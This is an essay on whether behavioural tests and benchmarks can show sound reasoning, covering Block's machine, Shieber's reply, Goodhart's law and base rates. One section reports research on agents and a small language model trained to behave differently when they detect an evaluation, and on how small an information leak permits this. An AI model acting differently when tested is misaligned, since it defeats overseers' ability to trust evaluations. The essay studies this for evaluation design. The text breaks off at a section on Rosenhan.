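# Can behavioural tests tell sound reasoning from unsound, and what does Goodhart's law do to them?

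## What would a test of sound reasoning have to show?

In a behavioural test of reasoning, the examiner sees only outputs, such as answers, actions and written explanations. School examinations and the puzzles that psychologists give to volunteers work this way. So do benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI systems. But the examiner usually wants to assess the process that produced the outputs. A teacher, for example, uses a pupil's answers to twenty sums only as evidence of whether the pupil understands fractions.

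Many such tests end in a pass or a fail, usually because someone has set a cutoff on a graded score. The result can have legal and commercial consequences. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether an AI model poses systemic risk, and developers of models that do pose it face heavier obligations, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). High scores also attract customers and prestige, and by Goodhart's law, a score that people try to raise tends to become a worse measure of the quality it stood for.

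### Right answers and sound processes

Suppose someone in 1990 reasons that every pope lives at the Vatican, that John Paul II lives at the Vatican, and that John Paul II is therefore a pope. The premises and conclusion are true, but the reasoning is bad, because by the same steps every Swiss Guard living at the Vatican would be a pope. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, the source of this example, pairs it with an argument of the same form, which concludes that the Earth is a basketball because both are round. An examiner who checked only the conclusion would give the reasoning about John Paul II full marks.

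Suppose two urns look alike, but one holds eighty red balls and twenty black, and the other holds twenty red and eighty black. A coin toss decides which urn a player gets. The player draws a red ball, puts it back, and draws red again. The probability of drawing two reds is 0.64 from the mostly red urn and 0.04 from the other, so the player correctly concludes that the chance of holding the mostly red urn is 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. In one such case out of seventeen, the player has the mostly black urn, and the answer "mostly red" is wrong even though the player made no mistake in reaching it.

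A test that counts only right answers can therefore pass an unsound reasoner (a false pass) or fail a sound one (a false fail).

Logicians use the word "sound" more narrowly. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All toasters are gold, everything gold is a time machine, so all toasters are time machines" is valid but unsound. A sound argument therefore always has a true conclusion, but a sound reasoner can reach a false one, as the player with the urn found out. Anyone can also inspect a whole argument on paper, whereas calling a person a sound reasoner is a claim about how they would handle cases nobody has yet raised. Sound reasoning, then, is forming conclusions or choices by a process that meets the relevant norms of logic, probability and evidence across the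 cases that matter, not only on the items in the test.

### Which norms?

Much of the research on human rationality has used what the philosopher Edward Stein called the Standard Picture. *Reason and Rationality* describes this as the view that the norms of reasoning come from formal theories such as logic, probability theory and decision theory.

Logic governs what follows from what. Someone who accepts that rain will stop the match, and that it is raining, should conclude that the match is off. Probability theory governs degrees of confidence, and the 94% above was calculated with it. Decision theory governs choices. For each option, the reasoner multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the highest total. The player is 94% sure that the urn is mostly red, but should turn down a bet that wins £10 if it is and loses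 £200 if it is not, because the average result is a loss of about £2.35. The reasoner also has to respond to evidence. The player's confidence should fall to 80% if a third draw comes out black, but should not change if the examiner merely rewords the question.

Sosis and Bishop (2013), in *Rationality*, contrast rule-based theories, which judge reasoning by whether it follows certain rules, with consequentialist ones, which judge it by what it tends to produce. Reliabilists look for a tendency to produce mostly true beliefs, and pragmatists look for a tendency to produce mostly useful ones. If sound reasoning is just reliable reasoning, a long record of right answers is fairly direct evidence of it, and the examiner need not care much about the process that produced them. On a rule-based view the same record is weaker evidence, because a process can break the rules and still do well on the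 questions asked. A single right answer is little evidence on either view, since even reliabilists are interested in a tendency.

It is less clear what sound reasoning means for AI systems. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a Stanford workshop on AI measurement where participants showed how far they agreed with deliberately provocative statements. There was almost no consensus on how to define "reasoning" in AI, or on whether AI systems have any such core property. The formal norms help somewhat, because they set a standard for conclusions and choices without requiring a machine to reach them the way a human would.

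### Competence and performance

Even someone who has mastered the norms of reasoning will sometimes make mistakes. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence, what a reasoner can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) made this distinction for language, separating a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it in actual speech, where limited memory, distraction and error interfere.

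*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Chaz Firestone, 2020) shows how the distinction between performance and competence has helped research on other minds. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore devised a test that doesn't require hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Researchers also changed the test for chimpanzees, but with a different result. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers does not learn to speak, perhaps only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the syntax.

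These cases also suggest that anyone who blames a failure on an incidental obstacle, rather than a lack of competence, should remove the obstacle and test again. Otherwise, no result could count against the claim of competence.

The same questions arise for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics can perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction almost entirely to doubt language models' successes, while taking the models' failures at face value.

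A model can fail a test of an ability it has. Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar, using pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences often gave better results than asking it which sentence was better. Answering a question about grammar is an extra demand, separate from tracking grammar. A model may also fail because it isn't allowed enough working. Many models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that allowing a longer chain of thought raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions.

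Success can also mislead. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a system that answers addition problems from a giant lookup table is not competent at addition, because it cannot solve problems missing from the table. A system that has learned a general procedure could count as competent, even if no human adds that way.

Whether an examiner should care more about competence or performance depends on the purpose of the test. A scientist studying the mind may want to measure competence under ideal conditions, while a hospital choosing a doctor for the night shift cares more about how well the doctor performs at four in the morning.

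### Construct validity

Nobody can observe competence directly. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. (It is unrelated to validity in logic, which describes the form of an argument.) The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test.

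Cronbach and Meehl explain the idea with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Using X only to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, another person could argue that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat over exams. To choose between these interpretations, researchers can collect results that the two predict differently. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety then looks like a better explanation than ambition.

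A test of reasoning can fail to measure the intended quality, or construct, in two ways, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* using terms from psychology. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the quality, as an exam consisting only of syllogisms would leave out probability. Construct irrelevance means something else affects the scores, as when difficult vocabulary turns a logic test into a reading test. Repeating the test will not expose either fault. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, notes that a benchmark can return the same score every time while systematically covering too little of its target. It also treats construct validity as a matter of several kinds of evidence rather than a single yes or no.

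These problems arise because people want to draw conclusions about more than the test items. Cronbach and Meehl's counsellor has to predict how a client will behave in situations that no study has correlated with the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka quote the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who holds that almost every interpretation of a test score goes "beyond the observations actually made". They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M(F) of a set of models F support an inference I only together with further assumptions A. Bolder inferences need more assumptions, and deciding to use a system requires still more. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), even a well-supported claim about a capability does not by itself justify applying a benchmark result in practice.

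### How developers train and score language models

In pretraining, a language model is trained to predict text. Developers run it over a large body of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. They then train it further, often on selected examples of good answers and worked reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring procedure rewards some of the attempts, and training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and other formal domains, a program can often check the result. When the reward depends only on the final answer, training repeatedly applies a behavioural test to the model.

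Developers use benchmarks to compare finished models. Freiesleben and Zezulka list the parts of a classic benchmark: a defined problem, a standard set of data with a portion held back for evaluation, a measure of success, and a public ranking. Benchmarks for language models are often simpler in form. MMLU, a popular one, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics from anatomy to world history, as the science journalist Ananya reports in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. The tester puts each question to the model, compares its choice with the answer key, and reports the percentage correct.

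### Three claims a tester might make

How well that percentage supports a tester's claim depends on what the claim is. Reuel's talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* gives the example of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. The AI company Anthropic presented a GPQA score of 87% as evidence of its Opus 4.5 model's "graduate level reasoning". One customer might take the same score as a sign that the model can write a research paper, and another as a sign that it can help with school homework. Interpretations like these rest on claims of three different sizes.

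The smallest is that *these answers are right*. It needs a correct answer key and honest marking, and very little inference.

A larger claim is that *similar answers will be right*. If the questions are a random sample from a wider pool, and the model's training did not include them, we can estimate how far the score is likely to be off. For a score of 87% on a test of 448 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. That figure holds only for questions from the same pool, and "similar" usually means something looser. Recht and colleagues built a new version of the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, following the original method of collecting pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. So a modest change of material can change models' absolute scores without changing how they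 rank. Salaudeen and colleagues think it reasonable to infer from success at International Mathematical Olympiad problems that a system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but they find it much harder to justify inferring human-expert-level mathematical reasoning.

That step belongs to the largest claim, that *the process behind the answers is sound*. Right answers can be misleading evidence for this claim. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and colleagues trained GPT-3, a model now several generations old, on multiplication problems and then checked its working as well as its answers. It was nearly perfect on problems like those in its training but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Some of its correct answers came with intermediate steps that were completely wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was sometimes relying on memory.

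In Ananya's report, Yanai Elazar, also of the Allen Institute, draws the strictest conclusion, that a good result on a dataset shows only that the model does well on that dataset. The stable rankings on ImageNet suggest that this is too strict about similar answers, but it is much more accurate about the process behind them. To identify that process, the tester has to rule out the others that would have produced the same answers, like Cronbach and Meehl's psychologist with the sweating students.

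## Can any set of answers prove that the reasoning behind them is sound?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a purely behavioural test for thought. According to *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026), Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but expected arguments over the meanings of "machine" and "think" to lead nowhere, so he replaced the question with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass for human, and then guesses which is which. If the judge can do no better than chance, Turing would count the machine as thinking.

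Turing set no pass mark for his test. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, Turing only predicted that machines would fool people 30% of the time by the year 2000. Yet when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges in a competition, its promoters announced that it had passed. Turing also didn't treat failure as proof that a machine cannot think. A person pretending to be a machine would do badly because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate, and a machine might likewise do something that should be called thinking and still be poor at imitating humans.

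A machine could say the right things without any thought behind them. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not by "the chance fall of symbols". Turing replied that we can't check other people's inner states either. Konigsberg thinks the two cases are very different, because we also know that other people have nervous systems like ours, grew up as we did and share our evolutionary history, which helps us infer what goes on inside them from what they say. The same holds for tests of reasoning. A teacher marking a logic paper already knows a good deal about how pupils' minds work and how much they can memorise, while someone testing an unfamiliar machine has much less to go on besides the answers.

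### Block's memorising machine

The best-known argument that answers are never enough to prove sound reasoning comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Before attacking Turing's idea, Block makes it as strong as he can. Human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so that any remark about the user's father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore replaces the judge with an assumed perfect standard for whether a reply is sensible. He also requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, because an intelligent person might play dumb or be unable to move. The resulting view is that intelligence is the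 capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block then describes a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence. Because English has a finite number of words, the number of strings of sentences that a typist could type in an hour is also finite, though enormous. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party always makes sense, and a very large, well-funded team could in principle list them all. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

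The machine searches this list. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. The judge can ask anything and will always get a sensible reply. Yet the machine, Block writes, "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the team did all the thinking before the conversation began.

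Block concludes that no behavioural capacity is enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He rules out only some kinds of processing, such as looking answers up in a list, and doesn't require the processing to be like ours. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and then found that their psychology worked quite differently from ours, he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

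Pruss (2024) also argues that we can work out, without any experiment, that some possible machine would pass a test of bounded length, whereas Turing thought that a machine's success would be a discovery.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine raises the same problem for tests of reasoning. It correctly answers any question the judge asks about logic or probability, with written working if the judge wants it, but never draws an inference. Whether that makes its reasoning unsound depends on which norms we use. On a rule-based view it does, because the machine follows no rules of inference. A reliabilist has more trouble saying what is wrong, since looking up answers in an accurate list is a very reliable way to get true ones. So Block's example is a stronger objection to behavioural tests if sound reasoning means taking the right steps.

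The machine is also absurdly large. Block cites an old estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might need 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the size doesn't matter because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and a single possible counterexample refutes such a claim, even if nobody could build it.

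### Ben-Yami's objection

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that its inner workings are the reason. He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, so the example actually supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he adds that there may be chaos inside as far as psychology is concerned.

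A longer conversation would easily distinguish the machine from Aunt Bertha. In the sixty-first minute it has nothing left to type, whereas she could go on talking and pick up the conversation again next week. Anyone who knew everything the machine would ever do could therefore tell them apart without looking inside it.

Block had already considered an objection about time limits. He replied that the team can write a longer list for a longer test, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. His opponent might answer that people would carry on indefinitely if we ignored death, boredom and limited memory. Block granted that this might be true, but said that spelling it out would require a theory of how memory, motivation and language work together inside a person, which is the kind of theory behaviourists wanted to do without.

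I doubt that an examiner needs to settle this dispute. Even if some behaviour would expose the machine, it lies outside the hour, and the transcript from that hour could be identical to a thinking person's. The examiner does need some reason to believe that nothing like Block's machine is taking the test.

### Shieber's reply: proof by random questioning

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) tries to supply that reason in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing a Turing test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence, but he thinks a slightly weaker kind of proof is possible.

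In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true by answering questions that the verifier chooses at random. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. The networks are too big for the verifier to check this directly, so the verifier secretly picks one by coin toss, shuffles its dots, and asks the prover which network it came from. If the structures differ, the prover can work out the answer. If they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both networks and the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore survives one round half the time, but twenty rounds only about once in a million. The verifier never reaches certainty, but can make the remaining doubt as small as necessary by adding rounds.

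Shieber argues that a Turing test can work in much the same way. We want to know what share of all possible conversations a machine would handle sensibly, but we can only try a few. He compares trying these few to throwing darts randomly at a black board with a red patch of unknown size. If 75 out of 100 darts hit the red, the patch probably covers more than half the board.

In Shieber's example, a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. Testers draw *k* conversations at random, and the machine passes if it replies sensibly in at least three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the general capacity passes is less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

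This exposes a machine that passed by luck, but Block's machine has the capacity. Shieber tries to exclude it by considering how much storage it would need. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so a conversation of *n* characters can go about 2ⁿ ways. Storing replies for the few conversations that testers actually hold takes little space, but storing replies for half of the possible conversations takes space that doubles with every extra character.

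Shieber then asks how much information could fit in the universe. He allows one bit for every region 10⁻³⁵ metres across, because quantum theory suggests that storing more would create a black hole. The total comes to less than 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A store of that size would run out after about 670 characters of conversation, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would be only about 800 words.

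Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, refines the calculation. A store as large as the universe gives a limit of 36.6 seconds. But a reply can't travel from the store to the judge faster than light, so a machine that size would often take billions of years to answer. Allowing for this lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, and a stricter bound on storage, based on surface area instead of volume, lowers it to about 18. For more ordinary machines the limit is a few seconds. One with a radius of a mile that stores a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds. Shieber concludes that a test this short doesn't deserve to be called a Turing test.

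I find this convincing against a machine that stores whole conversations. But Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open whether some other argument against the test succeeds. Block also suggested a smaller machine that stores fairly few conversations and uses a set of tricks like Weizenbaum's. It would only have to do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. Shieber's limits on storage don't exclude this machine or any other compact process that reaches good answers by bad steps. For a test of reasoning, such shortcuts are a much more realistic worry than a list the size of the universe.

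### Any fixed, known test can be passed without the ability

Shieber's calculation also assumes that the judge can ask anything, so it doesn't apply to a test whose questions the machine's builder already knows. GPQA, the science benchmark from the previous section, has 448 questions with four options each. Its answer key takes up 896 bits, which would fit in a text message.

No finite set of answers can prove that the reasoning behind them is sound. For any finite list of questions with known right answers, someone could write a program that stores those answers and responds at random to any other question. The program would get full marks on the test and be useless everywhere else. Making the questions harder or the list longer doesn't help, and neither does asking for written working, because the builder can store that too.

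Something similar can happen without a stored list. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a school inspector who is impressed by what the pupils know about eighteenth-century France, prime numbers and Mozart's operas. The inspector then learns that the principal had expected these questions and the school had taught nothing else for three years. The pupils have learned something, but the inspector can no longer judge their general education. The post recommends testing AI systems in ways their designers have not encountered or planned for.

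A list of questions and answers is therefore only part of the evidence. We also need to know how the examiner chose the questions. Shieber gives the example of a "cooked demo", in which a presenter sticks to topics that the program handles well. An outsider who reads the transcript can't tell the demo from a genuine test.

The examiner also has to know who is answering. Block describes a man who played brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

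### What Rice's theorem does and does not imply

The examiner might do better with access to the program's code, though a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 can seem to rule this out. The theorem concerns properties of which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

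Suppose an algorithm D could always determine whether a program correctly answers every question in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". For any program P, we could build a program Q that first runs P and then, if P stops, answers the logic question by a reliable method. Q would answer every question correctly if P stops, and would never answer anything if P runs for ever. Applying D to Q would show whether P stops. But Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program, so D can't exist.

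This rules out only a single method that works for every program. We can still prove that a particular program is correct, as programmers have done for programs that solve problems in propositional logic. A method can also work on many programs and return "don't know" for the rest.

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model that accepts prompts of limited length and always stops after a limited number of tokens. Such a model has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle an examiner could try them all. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens.

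The theorem is also about a program's answers, not how it reaches them. A stored table and a general procedure can give identical answers to every question, and then they share every property the theorem covers. Telling them apart requires looking inside the system, which may take only a few minutes if the program is short and clearly written.

### What random, hidden questions add

The program with the stored answer key fails as soon as someone asks it a question that isn't in the key. So the examiner can write a very large pool of questions, keep it secret, and draw from it at random. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the reasoner is sound, but it puts an upper limit on how often it is likely to go wrong.

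Suppose a reasoner gets 1% of the questions in the pool wrong. The chance that it answers 300 independently drawn questions without a mistake is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the examiner sees 300 right answers out of 300, then, an error rate of 1% or more can be rejected at the usual 95% level of confidence. (This is not the same as a 95% chance that the error rate is below 1%, which also depends on how common such reasoners were to begin with.)

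Ruling out a lower error rate takes many more questions. It takes about 3,000 flawless answers to rule out an error rate of one in a thousand, and about three million to rule out one in a million. Asking three million questions at one a minute, day and night, would take nearly six years. An examiner who insists on flawless answers will also reject some good reasoners. Someone who makes a mistake once in a thousand questions has about a 26% chance of making at least one in 300. Shieber's version avoids this by letting a machine pass despite some bad replies.

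All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose an examiner produces 300 questions by writing 30 templates and changing the names and numbers in each one ten times. If a reasoner tends to get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the test is equivalent to about 30 independent questions. A reasoner that fails on 1% of templates would then pass about 74% of the time, instead of 5%. Shieber notes, however, that a judge who chooses each question based on earlier replies may in theory find faults much faster than one who draws questions independently.

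The figures also assume that later questions will come from the same pool, in the same proportions. Suppose a reasoner always mishandles one type of problem, which makes up one in ten thousand of the examiner's questions. A random test of 300 questions has a 97% chance of missing it. That hardly matters if the problem stays rare. But if the reasoner is later used in an office where one question in ten is of that type, it will get a tenth of its work wrong, and the examiner could not have predicted this from the figures.

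Even with a perfect sample, the bound applies to the answers, not to the process that produced them. Random questions still provide some evidence about the process, because each new one gives an unsound process another chance to fail, and a process that relies on memory has to store more answers to keep responding correctly.

### Systems that can recognise a test

The remaining assumption is that the reasoner behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what follows if it doesn't. The paper is about alignment, roughly whether an AI system follows the goals and rules people intend it to, but the argument applies equally well to reasoning.

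The main theorem assumes that the evaluator sees the system's behaviour only in a finite set of interactions, that the system can respond to clues about whether it is being evaluated, and that two possible systems behave identically in those interactions but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test restricted to those interactions can tell the two systems apart. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability and says the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result".

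The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two such systems exist. We know they exist for a fixed list of questions, since the program with the stored answer key matches a sound reasoner on the list and nowhere else. The more interesting question is whether a realistic system could easily match a sound reasoner on a large number of tests without reasoning soundly.

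Santos-Grueiro gives two examples. In the first, a simulated agent has to cross a grid without falling into lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe route in the test, but appear only half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava whether or not there are guardrails. The other takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other agent 0.008%. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. More test runs would not have revealed the difference, because they would all have had guardrails.

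The other example is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro trained it to output one label when its instructions contained a standard phrase announcing an evaluation, and a different label when they announced ordinary use. On new prompts with the standard phrases, it chose the intended label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the phrases, it chose the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and produced neither label in about two thirds. So ordinary training can teach a model to switch its behaviour during a test, but this model had learned to react to particular words, not to the general idea of being under evaluation. The result is also little evidence of how often models come to behave differently when tested without being trained to.

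The same paper gives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use. Suppose the two are equally likely, and let *I* be the information, in nats, that all the system's observations together carry about which one it is in. The probability of any given action can then differ between the two by at most √(2*I*). If the observations carry no such information, the system has to behave the same way in both.

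Even a small leak of information about whether the system is being tested allows a large difference in behaviour between tests and real use. One bit would be enough to distinguish the two with certainty, but just 0.03 bits allows the probability of an action to differ between them by about 20 percentage points. This is another reason to draw test questions from real use and present them in the same format, since anything peculiar to the test is a possible clue.

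### Intelligence relative to an evaluator

If no set of answers can rule out every unsound process, it may be better to say which of them a particular examiner could have detected. Murty, Paradise and Sharma develop this idea in *Pseudointelligence* (2023) by analogy with randomness. Suppose Tessa tosses a coin and Obi calls it. The toss is random enough for a fair game if Obi has only his eyesight, but not if he has sensors that measure how the coin leaves Tessa's hand and a computer fast enough to predict how it will land. Murty and colleagues think that a claim of intelligence likewise makes sense only relative to a specified evaluator.

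They define a capability, *μ*, by the acceptable responses to each question. An evaluator, *e*, questions a model, *g*, over several rounds, without seeing inside it, and may base each question on earlier responses. At the end it accepts or rejects the model. The evaluator fails to distinguish the model from the real capability if

|Pr[*e* accepts *g*] − Pr[*e* accepts *μ*]| ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is a small number chosen in advance. For example, if an evaluator accepts the real capability 95% of the time and the model 93% of the time, the difference is 0.02, and the model passes when *ε* is 0.05. Murty and colleagues apply the word "pseudointelligent" to the procedure that trains the model. For every capability in some class, that procedure must be very likely to produce a model that passes, even against an evaluator trained on its own examples of the capability.

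This framework covers Block's machine, which an evaluator can't distinguish from Aunt Bertha in one hour but can in two. The definition leaves aside Block's question of whether the machine is really intelligent, but it makes the examiner state what the test could detect.

Murty and colleagues conclude that as developers put more resources into their models, examiners should put more into evaluation, including more examples and computing power. They also conclude that a model's approval of its own answers can't support a claim of intelligence if the evaluator is just the same trained model, because an evaluator needs independent examples of the capability. Their framework does not yet have proven bounds on how many examples an evaluator needs compared with the model.

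By this standard, a fixed set of questions such as GPQA is a rather weak evaluator, because every model gets the same questions, with no follow-up to a suspicious answer.

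## What does a pass-or-fail verdict lose?

Suppose an examiner grades a reasoning test out of 100 and passes everyone who scores at least 60. A reasoner who scores 61 gets the same verdict as one who scores 98, but a different verdict from one who scores 59. The choice of pass mark also affects whether false passes or false fails will be more common.

### Moving the cutoff

Sound reasoners sometimes make mistakes and unsound ones sometimes guess correctly, so the two groups' scores overlap. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average is 73 for sound reasoners and 47 for unsound ones. With a cutoff of 60, about 90% of the sound reasoners and 10% of the unsound ones pass. Raising the cutoff to 70 fails nearly all the unsound reasoners but also 38% of the sound ones, while lowering it to 50 passes nearly all the sound reasoners but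 also 38% of the unsound ones.

Medical researchers call these rates sensitivity and specificity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines sensitivity as the proportion of people with a condition whom a test correctly identifies, and specificity as the proportion of people without the condition whom it correctly identifies. If the condition is soundness, sensitivity is the share of sound reasoners who pass, and specificity is the share of unsound reasoners who fail. Both are 90% at a cutoff of 60. Moving the cutoff raises one and lowers the other, so an examiner who wants to improve both needs a better test, perhaps one with more questions.

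### The same test in two groups

An employer usually wants to know how many of the people who passed reason soundly, and that depends on who took the test.

A test might pass 90% of sound reasoners and 10% of unsound ones. If 500 sound and 500 unsound reasoners take it, 450 of the first group and 50 of the second pass, so 90% of those who pass are sound. If 100 sound and 900 unsound reasoners take it, 90 from each group pass, so only half of those who pass are sound. The test and the cutoff are the same in both cases, but the base rate, the share of sound reasoners among those tested, has fallen from 50% to 10%.

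| Cutoff | Sound reasoners who pass | Unsound reasoners who pass | Share of passes that are sound (500 sound, 500 unsound) | Share of passes that are sound (100 sound, 900 unsound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 38% | 72% | 22% |
| 60 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 70 | 62% | 1% | 98% | 87% |

The verdict also hides large differences among the people who pass. In the group with 900 unsound reasoners, someone who scores 61 has about a 13% chance of being sound, while someone who scores 85 has about a 99% chance. An employer who sees only "pass" has to treat them alike.

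Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. The test with a cutoff of 60 doesn't manage this in the second group. It gives the right verdict on 90 sound reasoners and 810 unsound ones, or 900 people out of 1,000. An examiner who failed everybody without a test would also be right 900 times. (The test may still be worth giving, because it produces a shortlist in which half the people are sound instead of a tenth.)

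All this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one group to the next. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, that follows only if having the disease is the only thing that affects the test result. The result of a reasoning test often depends on more than whether the reasoning is sound. For example, unsound reasoners who make one subtle mistake will pass more often than those who guess, and coaching can raise the scores of people whose reasoning hasn't improved.

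The examiner also needs another way to tell who reasons soundly before measuring either rate. Doctors can sometimes compare a cheap test with a more authoritative one, which they used to call a gold standard. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* notes that many now prefer the term "reference standard", because the authoritative test may have faults of its own. There is no agreed reference standard for sound reasoning, so any claim that a reasoning test is "90% sensitive" is only as reliable as the method used to decide which reasoners were sound.

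### One cutoff for an uneven quality

So far every reasoner has been either sound or unsound, but real reasoners are usually better at some things than others. Suppose Ada gets 95% of algebra questions right but only 35% of questions about how much to trust a witness. On a test with equal numbers of each, Ada scores 65% and passes. The score rises to 83% if four fifths of the questions are algebra, and falls to 47%, a fail, if four fifths are about testimony. The verdict therefore depends on the examiner's mix of questions as well as on Ada, and a pass doesn't show that Ada can judge witnesses well enough to serve on a jury.

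Difficulty causes a similar problem. A reasoner who gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, will solve about 96% of two-step problems but only 45% of forty-step ones. Whether this reasoner passes depends on how long the problems are.

Scores also vary between occasions. Suppose Ben would average 62 over many sittings, with a standard deviation of 5 points from one sitting to the next. Ben would reach the cutoff of 60 about two times in three. If Ben took the test twice with no change in ability, there would be a 45% chance of one pass and one fail. Someone who averaged 85 would almost always pass, so the verdict is least reliable for people close to the cutoff, where it makes the most difference.

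### Rosenhan's pseudo-patients

Psychiatrists diagnose mental illness mainly from what patients say and do, much as an examiner judges reasoning from answers. *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (Rosenhan, 1973) reported a test of whether hospital staff could tell the sane from the insane.

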